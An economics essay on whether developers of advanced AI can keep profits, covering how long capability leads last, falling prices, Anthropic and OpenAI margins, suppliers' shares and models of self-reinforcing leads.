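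But AGIs also resemble manufactured goods, because they run on chips and electricity. When demand for a product rises, factories make more of it, and its price usually falls in the long run. The first principle implies that running an AGI will stay expensive, because each one can always find valuable work, while the second implies that it will become cheap. Byrnes treats this conflict as a race in which manufacturers profit by making more chips and robots whenever the price is high, and AGIs profit by starting new projects whenever it is low. Because both keep expanding, he concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year if property rights survive and AGIs do not seize power.

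Something like this has already happened on a small scale in the freelance market. Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. Total earnings therefore rose by roughly 65 percent. In professional services that combine AI with expert knowledge, both volume and earnings rose. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also finds larger budgets for projects related to AI. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work, so independent figures would be more convincing.

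Byrnes is right that today's spending does not limit what AGIs could earn in total. But more work does not necessarily mean more rent for each worker. When a city doubles in size, it has many more jobs, but most new arrivals earn the going wage. Byrnes guesses that the computing for an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour. If many firms could run equally capable AGIs at that cost, competition would push the price of their work toward that cost, no matter how much work there was.

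Byrnes's critics also ask who would pay for what AI produces. Companies buy things so that they can sell something else, but the final buyer has to want the product for its own sake, and people who had lost their wages could not buy much. Byrnes partly agrees. He says that if people could earn money only from jobs in which customers preferred a human, their combined wealth would dwindle as they spent it on goods made by AI. They would need another income, such as investment returns or government payments.

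Byrnes replies that AGIs need not want films or cars to be buyers. Jeff Bezos spends part of his fortune on building rockets, and an AGI with the goal of curing cancer would pay for laboratories and computing. Critics answer that Bezos is spending his own money and does not need it back. If every large company put its funds into rockets with no prospect of a return, its investors' wealth would collapse. An AI system managing someone else's money has the same problem, so its projects must either earn a return from a customer or give its owner something the owner wants.

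Byrnes regards this as a matter of accounting, since the laboratories and factories would be real whoever owned them. That is a good answer about how fast the economy could grow, but it is less helpful about profit, which depends on ownership. An AGI could create demand without a human customer only if it had its own money or its owner cared about the project for its own sake.

Growth would also take time. Byrnes gives the example of a sudden fourfold increase in demand for socks, which would keep socks expensive until manufacturers built more factories. Chip factories take years to build, so during a lead of a few months the supply of computing power could grow only slowly, and those who already owned chips could charge more for them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run, in which output growth comes to depend on the growth of computing power, and wages settle at the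 value of the computing power that could do the same work. If that is right, an AGI that had to rent its chips could find plenty of new work and still pay much of the income to their owner.

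## How long a lead in capability lasts

Because the rent lasts only as long as the lead, the length of the lead largely decides whether it was worth paying for. The return on getting ahead is roughly

net gain ≈ extra profit per month × months of lead − cost of gaining the lead

Suppose that being the only seller of an AGI brings in an extra $500 million a month, and that developing it first cost $2 billion more than developing it at the same time as competitors would have.

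| Lead | Extra profit during the lead | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 4 months | $2 billion | zero |
| 24 months | $12 billion | $10 billion |

Short leads are probably worth less than this, because customers need time to test a new model before they rely on it. If nobody pays during the first month, the two-month lead loses half its income and the 24-month lead loses a twenty-fourth.

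How far prices fall also depends on who catches up. A second developer that is short of computing power may not push prices all the way down to cost. An open-weight model puts more pressure on prices, because anyone with the hardware can download it, run it and sell its output.

### Time at the top of the rankings

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It counted the days from each top-scoring model's release until the release of the next model to beat it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

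The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Seven weeks therefore underestimates how long a developer keeps the lead.

But some of these leads were too small to be worth much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still in first place with 161.3 points, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days after it, scored 161.0. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Anthropic had effectively caught up.

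The two companies were still close in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month, so a recount might not give exactly 17 leaders. But it would be surprising if a recount showed a lead close to 24 months, twice as long as GPT-4's.

### The gap to open-weight models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the same index in May 2026 to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model had been no better. The gap averaged four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

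"No better" allows for error in the scores. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. That rule is generous to open-weight models, and when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, but only of hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2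 got only as far on this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, and its *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture being assembled. The table collects these results.

| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
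| Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general index | since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, short hacking tasks | mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, simulated network attack | mid-2026 | almost 7 months | AISI |

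The gap has no clear trend. It grew slightly on the general index, but AISI found that it shrank in hacking, where it had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The longer gap on the network attack may matter more for an AGI, which would earn much of its money from long jobs. However, AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

All these figures measure how long rivals took to match an older model, and matching the current one may take a different amount of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, was level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from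 April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

### How rivals catch up

Published research helps other developers catch up with the leader. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, and kept most of the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, with a paper describing its training. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed competitors by a few months, and after that any developer could start from DeepSeek's paper.

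Employees also carry knowledge to competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs without taking any documents still knows which expensive experiments failed.

A rival can also use distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently, but it requires access to the leading model and may copy some skills better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model at hacking but far behind the American leaders. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason.

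Finally, latecomers need less computing power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a rival that arrives four months after the leader can do the same work with about 30 percent less computing than the leader used at launch. The leader can adopt the new methods too, so they don't put it at a disadvantage, but they do make the market cheaper to enter.

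### The falling price of a fixed capability

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a few letters or a short word long. The price per token can be misleading because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses twice as many tokens, the customer pays the same for the job.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell by a factor of 13 a year.

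*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in the price per token, about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 after adjusting for quality. The margin of error runs from about 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline came in two months, when developers released strong new models at low prices, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu has since withdrawn this claim. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, and the data could not distinguish a rise from a fall.

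Much of the remaining disagreement arises because Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI track the cheapest way to reach a given standard. A job that costs $100 today would cost about $84 in four months at Zhu's rate, $46 to $58 at Gundlach and colleagues' rate, and $43 at Epoch AI's. The faster rates are more relevant to an AGI's rent, which depends on the cheapest rival.

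According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. To earn rent for 24 months, a developer would have to keep rivals out of a market where prices can fall that much in about the same time.

Prices can fall without profits disappearing, because costs have fallen too. Gundlach and colleagues separated the effect of lower costs from that of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which should sell at close to cost because many firms can host them. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than those of open-weight models. Most of the decline seems to come from better algorithms and less of it from competition, so developers may have kept much of their margin.

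Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to the same study. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes such increases to models taking on longer jobs. It estimates that leading models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks at which they succeed half the time. If an AI costs so little compared with a person, a further price cut makes little difference to a customer choosing between the two, but it matters much more to a customer choosing between two AIs.

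Many customers also don't need the best model. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American firms paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Some of that drop probably came from firms switching to weaker models, because the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53 to 45 percent in roughly a month.

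### Why the real lead may be longer

Benchmarks can hide a lead when several models answer nearly every question correctly, because a better model can't score much higher. This problem seems limited so far, since Zhu finds that leading models cluster within five points of the maximum on only three of 64 benchmarks. Training on the test questions may distort the results more. Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could check show signs of it, and Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

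A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in how much paid work a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are less than three points apart on Epoch AI's index, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A rival within three points of an AGI might still be unable to do many of the jobs that customers were paying the AGI to do.

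Release dates can also give the wrong length for a lead, because developers can use a model before they sell it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival releases an open-weight model that matches it in August. The measured gap is four months, but the company had the capability for seven months before the rival's release. If the rival also held its model back for three months, the true gap would still be four months, so the error in the measured gap is the difference between the two delays.

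In 2026, some developers kept strong models from most customers. Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it gave selected organisations access before the public release through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests that a few users can get a lot done with a model that nobody else has, though it doesn't prove that Mythos found the vulnerabilities.

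OpenAI gave only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Google has since set public prices for Argon, which the programmer Simon Willison lists as doubling on December 1, so a developer does not always have to cut the price of a new model.

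Restricting access to a model makes it harder to distill and gives rivals less to study, but it also reduces sales. In the example at the start of this section, four months of open sales brought in $2 billion. If restricting the AGI to a few partners cut the extra profit to $50 million a month, even a 24-month lead would bring in only $1.2 billion. Restricting access would be more profitable if the developer had a more valuable use for the model than selling its work, such as speeding up research on the next model, because the lead might then grow.

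## How much AI developers keep, and how much goes to suppliers and users

A developer that has lost its lead still has to charge more than it costs to run its model, because it also has to pay for training. Prices well above running costs therefore do not by themselves show that a developer is earning rent.

### Training costs and running costs

Call the cost of training a model F and the cost of using it for one more job c. If a developer sells q jobs before the model goes out of date, then

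average cost per job = F ÷ q + c

In the translation example, c was $10 and training cost $1 billion.

| Jobs sold | Training cost per job | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $110 |
| 50 million | $20 | $30 |
| 200 million | $5 | $15 |

Suppose customers want 200 million translations, and two developers with equally good models each sell half of them. Each then has an average cost of $20 per translation. If they undercut each other until the price falls to the $10 running cost, neither recovers any of its $1 billion. At $20, both break even, counting a normal return to investors as part of the $1 billion. The price is then twice the running cost, but none of the mark-up is rent, because neither developer would have trained a model without it. At $25, each earns a rent of $500 million. A single seller charging just under $30 would earn a rent of about $3 billion.

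As with start-ups, successful models also have to cover the cost of failed ones. If half of all training runs fail, each successful model has to bring in $2 billion above its running costs for investors as a group to break even.

A developer can't recover its training costs by closing down, so in a price war it will keep selling at any price above $10. When the next model is due, a developer that doesn't expect to recover the new F can leave the market, offer something its rivals lack, or stop matching their price cuts. Prices close to c can therefore last for one generation of models but not for many, unless somebody pays for training without expecting a return.

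### The case for a few dominant developers

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that the cost of staying at the frontier could leave very few developers in the market. Spending on computing power for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If customers pay developers a total of $30 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, three equal developers can break even. If that cost triples to $30 billion while the total from customers only doubles to $60 billion, there is room for two.

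Korinek and Vipra suspect that this squeeze contributed to three deals in 2024 in which larger companies in effect took over smaller developers: Microsoft took over Inflection AI, Amazon took over Adept, and Google took over Character.AI. But if the market grows as fast as the cost of training, it can support as many developers as before. They do not claim to know which will grow faster.

Size has other advantages. A single model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so a developer can spread F over many industries. Some inputs are scarce. One estimate in early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 percent, and newcomers had to pay a premium to hire experienced researchers away from the leaders. Data from users can improve a model, although Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of better quality.

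Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A company that owns both a model and the cloud computing its rivals need could refuse to supply them, and one that owns popular office software could build its own model into that software. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing models to compete with it.

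Yet they found fierce competition. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 in less than 20 months, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the second in only about 55 percent of comparisons. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent over the same period, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so newcomers with enough money could still enter the market. Meta gave its models away, which it could afford because it earned its money from advertising.

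This is partly because investors hoped for large profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until most had failed and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. The prospect of future rents drew in so many competitors that nobody earned any at the time. Unlike a social network, though, a chatbot mostly doesn't become more useful as more people join, so AI developers may have a harder time keeping customers once the price war is over.

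### Complementary assets

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj also expect a concentrated market, but they put less weight on the model itself. They start from the economist David Teece's 1986 theory that an innovator's profit depends on whether others can copy the innovation and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell it. Patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, for example, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

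Patents give AI developers little protection. Secrecy and practical know-how work better, but knowledge spreads as engineers change jobs. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect lasting profits to go to whoever controls six complementary assets: computing power, the systems that run models for large numbers of users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and data from users. They predict that a few large companies will hold most of these and that newcomers will mainly build applications on other companies' models, much as app makers depend on the owners of smartphone platforms. They think the best hope for an open market is a "rogue" technology giant that releases its models to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but Chinese developers have since taken on much of that role.

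Anthropic only partly fits the prediction. It began in 2021 without a cloud business or a large base of users, yet it now reports more revenue than OpenAI. It relies instead on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power, resell its Claude models to their own customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. An innovator doesn't need to own an asset if several owners compete to rent it out, but it has to give them a share of the money.

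### Is general intelligence interchangeable?

The opposing view is the convergence argument from the first section, that self-improving AI will leave every laboratory selling the same thing at cost. Profits would then go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce. Similarly, hedge funds today compete hard with one another while Bloomberg profits from selling financial data to all of them.

The argument works best if training ends. If an AGI were the last model anyone needed, every developer would already have spent its training cost, F, and the price could stay at c forever while investors bore the loss. If developers have to keep training to stay level with one another, the price has to cover a new F each time or they will stop. Competition between identical products could then eliminate rents while still leaving the price above c.

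Some critics reply that investors may not mind if the company is unprofitable. Very rich people gain little from more money, they argue, and may care more about new medicines, longer lives or the prestige of having paid for them. This could explain why people would fund the company, but these critics still accept that it would be unprofitable.

Another reply is that a developer could use the AGI in its own businesses before selling access to anyone. That could be very profitable, but only until a second developer offered a similar model to those businesses' competitors, so how much the first developer earned would depend on how long its lead lasted.

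A third is that automation will move income from workers to owners of capital, including the owners of AI companies. But if access to AGI sells at cost, that income could go instead to people who own land, minerals, power stations or chips.

### Margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. In the first half of 2025, it kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, close to what would be expected in the price war Korinek and Vipra described. A year later it kept 85 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So far, close rivals have not driven the margin to zero.

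The table shows what Anthropic spent for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, based partly on Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| Cost | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $15 |
| Fees to sales partners, and marketing | $19 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | at least $36 |
| Staff and everything else | at most $34 |
| Total | $104 |

The 85-cent figure depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research, which it does not disclose. Counting more of it as research raises the figure. But Anthropic's total spending on computing was 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 45 cents of each dollar of revenue before partner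 fees and marketing, so its prices are clearly well above c.

The evidence of rent is weaker, because Anthropic spent the whole mark-up and $693 million more. But much of that spending was for models that customers will buy later, so the models already on sale may earn a rent despite the loss. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's total operating costs were about $3.3 billion. A year later, it had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, from models based partly on the earlier work. The comparison is rough, since it ignores what Anthropic spent in between, but those models probably repaid their costs. If each new model costs several times as much as the last, a developer can make money on every one and still have nothing to pay its owners.

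OpenAI's position is very different, although its best models are about as capable. The table shows the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its updated filing, summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's come from investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and are reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

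| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The companies' revenues and operating losses are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI's operating loss also excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Adjusting for these differences could narrow the revenue gap, but it would not remove most of the gap in losses.

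Revenue run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year, are even less reliable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, in line with the $65 billion that Reuters had reported from an unnamed source. But the nearly $70 billion reported for OpenAI, also from unnamed sources, now looks much too high. OpenAI has since told investors that its run rate is about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than they had heard a month before, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. The lower figure fits OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up 50 percent from the previous quarter, which suggests that September sales were running at about $45 billion a year. The two companies' combined run rate is therefore below $120 billion, not the $135 billion that the earlier reports implied.

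Headline losses, by contrast, can make a developer's business look worse than it is. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of loans that investors could exchange for shares, according to Hindustan Times. The loans rose in value because investors thought the company was worth more.

### Why prices have stayed above running costs

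Limited capacity is probably the main reason. If the two developers with identical models each have enough computing power for only 60 million of the 200 million translations, customers for the other 80 million have to pay the $30 that firms with an older AI charge. Both developers can then charge just under $30, because neither could serve the extra customers that a lower price would attract. Each earns about $200 million after paying for training.

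Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. It usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, its computing bill did not rise as fast. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the 85 percent margin therefore comes from buying capacity before others knew how valuable it would be. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue to pay for it. A period of spare capacity would be a much better test of whether the leading models are interchangeable.

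Switching costs are harder to judge. The Indian Express reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic as a year earlier, even after counting those who spent less or left. This seems to conflict with Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, who argues that the company's growth comes from a rush to use AI agents and that it has "no moat and no loyalty", but customers can spend more without being locked in. They may have increased their spending on OpenAI's models just as quickly, or they may be ready to leave as soon as a cheaper model is good enough.

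OpenAI is now testing this by cutting the prices of its latest models to win market share, Jin reports. Anthropic has cut prices too. It says Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, partly because the model is more efficient, and that its margins have held up. If Anthropic's margins continue to hold up while OpenAI has spare capacity, that will be good evidence that customers see a real difference between the two companies' models.

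OpenAI's famous brand has so far done more to attract users than to earn profits. Its models, sold by OpenAI itself and by Microsoft, had 69 percent of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, but businesses later moved spending to Anthropic. ChatGPT still has well over a billion weekly users, but only about 8.5 percent of them pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest cost money to serve, and OpenAI has started showing them advertisements. The brand may yet earn a rent, as Google's did in web search.

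### What investors expect

Share prices are one way to measure expected rents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors before it listed and still had $131 billion of it in the bank. Its shares went on sale in November at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might still have to issue. If a competitor could build an equally good company for $141 billion, nobody should pay ten times as much for this one. Buyers must therefore expect Anthropic to earn large rents that competitors cannot compete away.

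Investors may be wrong. Graylin compares AI developers with Cisco, which made equipment for the internet and briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then fell by at least 86 percent and took 25 years to recover, even though the internet and Cisco's revenue kept growing. The case shows that investors can badly misjudge a company's future profits even when they are right about the technology. But Cisco sold the equipment that other companies used, which makes it more like Nvidia than Anthropic.

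### The suppliers' share

Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in a single quarter, more than three times the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The leading chip supplier has so far taken in far more of the money in AI than the two leading developers. The comparison does not measure rent, because Nvidia sells to many other customers and its revenue has to cover the cost of making the chips.

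OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press, show how much a cloud company can receive from an AI developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the shortfall.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers even more, about $895 billion according to The Tech Portal, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless sales keep growing quickly, Anthropic will have to pay its suppliers partly out of investors' money. It raised another $81 billion when it listed, so it has plenty of that for now.

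Much of this money will not go to Nvidia. Of the roughly $800 billion in deals that Tom's Hardware could identify, a little over half is for Google-designed chips and a little under a third is for Nvidia's. Amazon's chips account for part of the rest. Nvidia's largest customers are paying its competitors to expand. A supplier's rents usually erode this way, though chip factories take years to build.

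Cloud companies receive a lot of money from developers, but they also have large fixed costs. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Once a data centre exists, its owner is better off renting it out cheaply than leaving it empty, so overbuilding could start a price war among cloud companies too. Investors have begun to doubt that the spending will pay off quickly, and Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

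The contracts determine who would lose most if demand fell short. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. But it can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so SpaceXAI carries much of the risk. Under that deal, which is worth up to $120.5 billion, SpaceXAI earns money by renting chips to a competing AI developer.

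Cloud companies' reported profits are a poor guide to rents, because part of those profits depends on how investors value the AI developers. Graylin notes that income from stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. If investors have overestimated the developers' future rents, those gains will disappear.

### The users' share

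Company accounts don't show what customers gain from AI beyond what they pay for it. The gain is probably large on tasks that models can do reliably. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time. At that cost, the buyer keeps most of the saving even after paying for failed attempts and some checking.

Graylin argues that the firms using AI, and eventually their customers, will get most of the benefit. His evidence includes a study of 51 companies' AI projects that he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI agents worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, and 30 percent where people had to approve the AI's work. Companies using the same technology for the same purposes got very different results, which the researchers attribute to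 how each company was organised.

The study looked only at successful projects, so the average company should expect smaller gains. It also measured productivity, not profit. Competitors can usually rent the same model, so a firm keeps the gain only if its competitors cannot reorganise as well as it has. Otherwise the gain goes to consumers, who received nearly all the gains from earlier innovations by Nordhaus's estimate.

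## When a lead in AI grows instead of shrinking

Rivals usually wear a lead away, but a developer can also use its lead to get further ahead. If that second effect is stronger, the rent keeps growing instead of ending after a few months. A very small model captures the contest. Call the size of the lead g, and suppose that

change in g per year = (f − d) × g

The feedback rate, f, measures how fast being ahead puts the leader further ahead. The diffusion rate, d, measures how fast rivals close the gap by copying, hiring and buying the same equipment.

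Suppose a developer's model does 10 percent more work per dollar than the next best. If f is 0.3 a year and d is 0.5 a year, the lead shrinks at a rate of 20 percent a year and halves in about 3.5 years. If f is instead 0.5 and d is 0.3, the lead grows at that rate and doubles in about 3.5 years.

| Year | Lead when f = 0.3 and d = 0.5 | Lead when f = 0.5 and d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
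| 3.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 74% |

A 20 percent lead would also halve in 3.5 years with the first pair of values and double with the second, so a bigger head start does not change whether the lead grows or shrinks.

A lead can hold steady even if it doesn't produce further gains. Suppose a leader loses a fifth of its lead each year but also gains two percentage points a year from something unrelated to the lead, such as a richer investor. The lead settles at 10 percent, where the yearly loss is also two points. The gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed at three or four months since 2023, but it could be a steady lead of this kind, so it isn't evidence that feedback is already as strong as diffusion.

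### Three ways a lead can feed itself

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, but this adds to f only if rivals cannot do the same. Selling the model as soon as it is ready also speeds up competitors' research, so the feedback is strongest when the developer keeps the model to itself, as UberTool planned to do with its tools.

Faster research could raise rents even if it sped up everyone's progress equally. In early 2026, a four-month gap equaled about eight points on Epoch AI's index. If everyone progressed twice as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points, so each month of the lead could be worth more.

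Deploying an AI model also yields data, which could let one company take the whole market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how in a theoretical model. A better AI model attracts more users, and their feedback improves it further, but old data gradually loses its value. If firms learn from new data faster than the old data decays, any small advantage grows until one firm dominates, even if the competitors started out equal. The paper tests this in simulations rather than on real companies. The effect seems weak so far, since ChatGPT's huge number of users did not stop businesses from moving their spending to Anthropic.

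Profit can pay for more hardware, which makes the next model better and can bring in more profit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regard this loop as plainly under way inside AI companies, but note that outside investors, not customers, finance most of what these companies spend. A runner-up can therefore buy as many chips as the leader as long as investors are willing to fund it. OpenAI is losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and is still expanding. Reinvested profit would widen the leader's advantage much faster if investors stopped funding the runner-up.

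### A model of two rival blocs

The three kinds of feedback can also strengthen one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this for two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its early lead in AI until rivals can no longer catch up. This is narrower than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination.

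Sytsma's model tracks a technology gap (how good each bloc's AI is), a deployment gap (how much work the AI does) and a hardware gap (how many chips, data centres and power stations there are to run it). Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- technology gap: + β × deployment gap − r₁ × technology gap
- deployment gap: + ρ × technology gap − r₂ × deployment gap
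- hardware gap: + μ × income gap − r₃ × hardware gap

The number β is the strength of learning from deployment, ρ is how much deployment increases with better technology, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. Each r is the rate at which a gap would shrink if nothing else affected it. (Sytsma writes these rates as λ, with the opposite sign.) For technology, r₁ equals d − f in the small model. It is negative if AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

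If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, a further term limits deployment, and only the AI that runs produces learning. Sytsma also distinguishes fast capital, where investment in ordinary machines and buildings responds at once to higher productivity, from slow capital, where the response takes years. This gives four cases, and the table shows what must be true for the gaps to close.

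| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | r₁ × r₂ > β × ρ | r₁ × (r₃ − μ) > β × μ |
| Slow capital | Same condition; the income gap just opens more slowly | Same condition, plus others that stop delayed investment from overshooting |

The full conditions also require the shrinking rates to outweigh any growing ones in total, but the conditions in the table already imply this over the range of values Sytsma considers.

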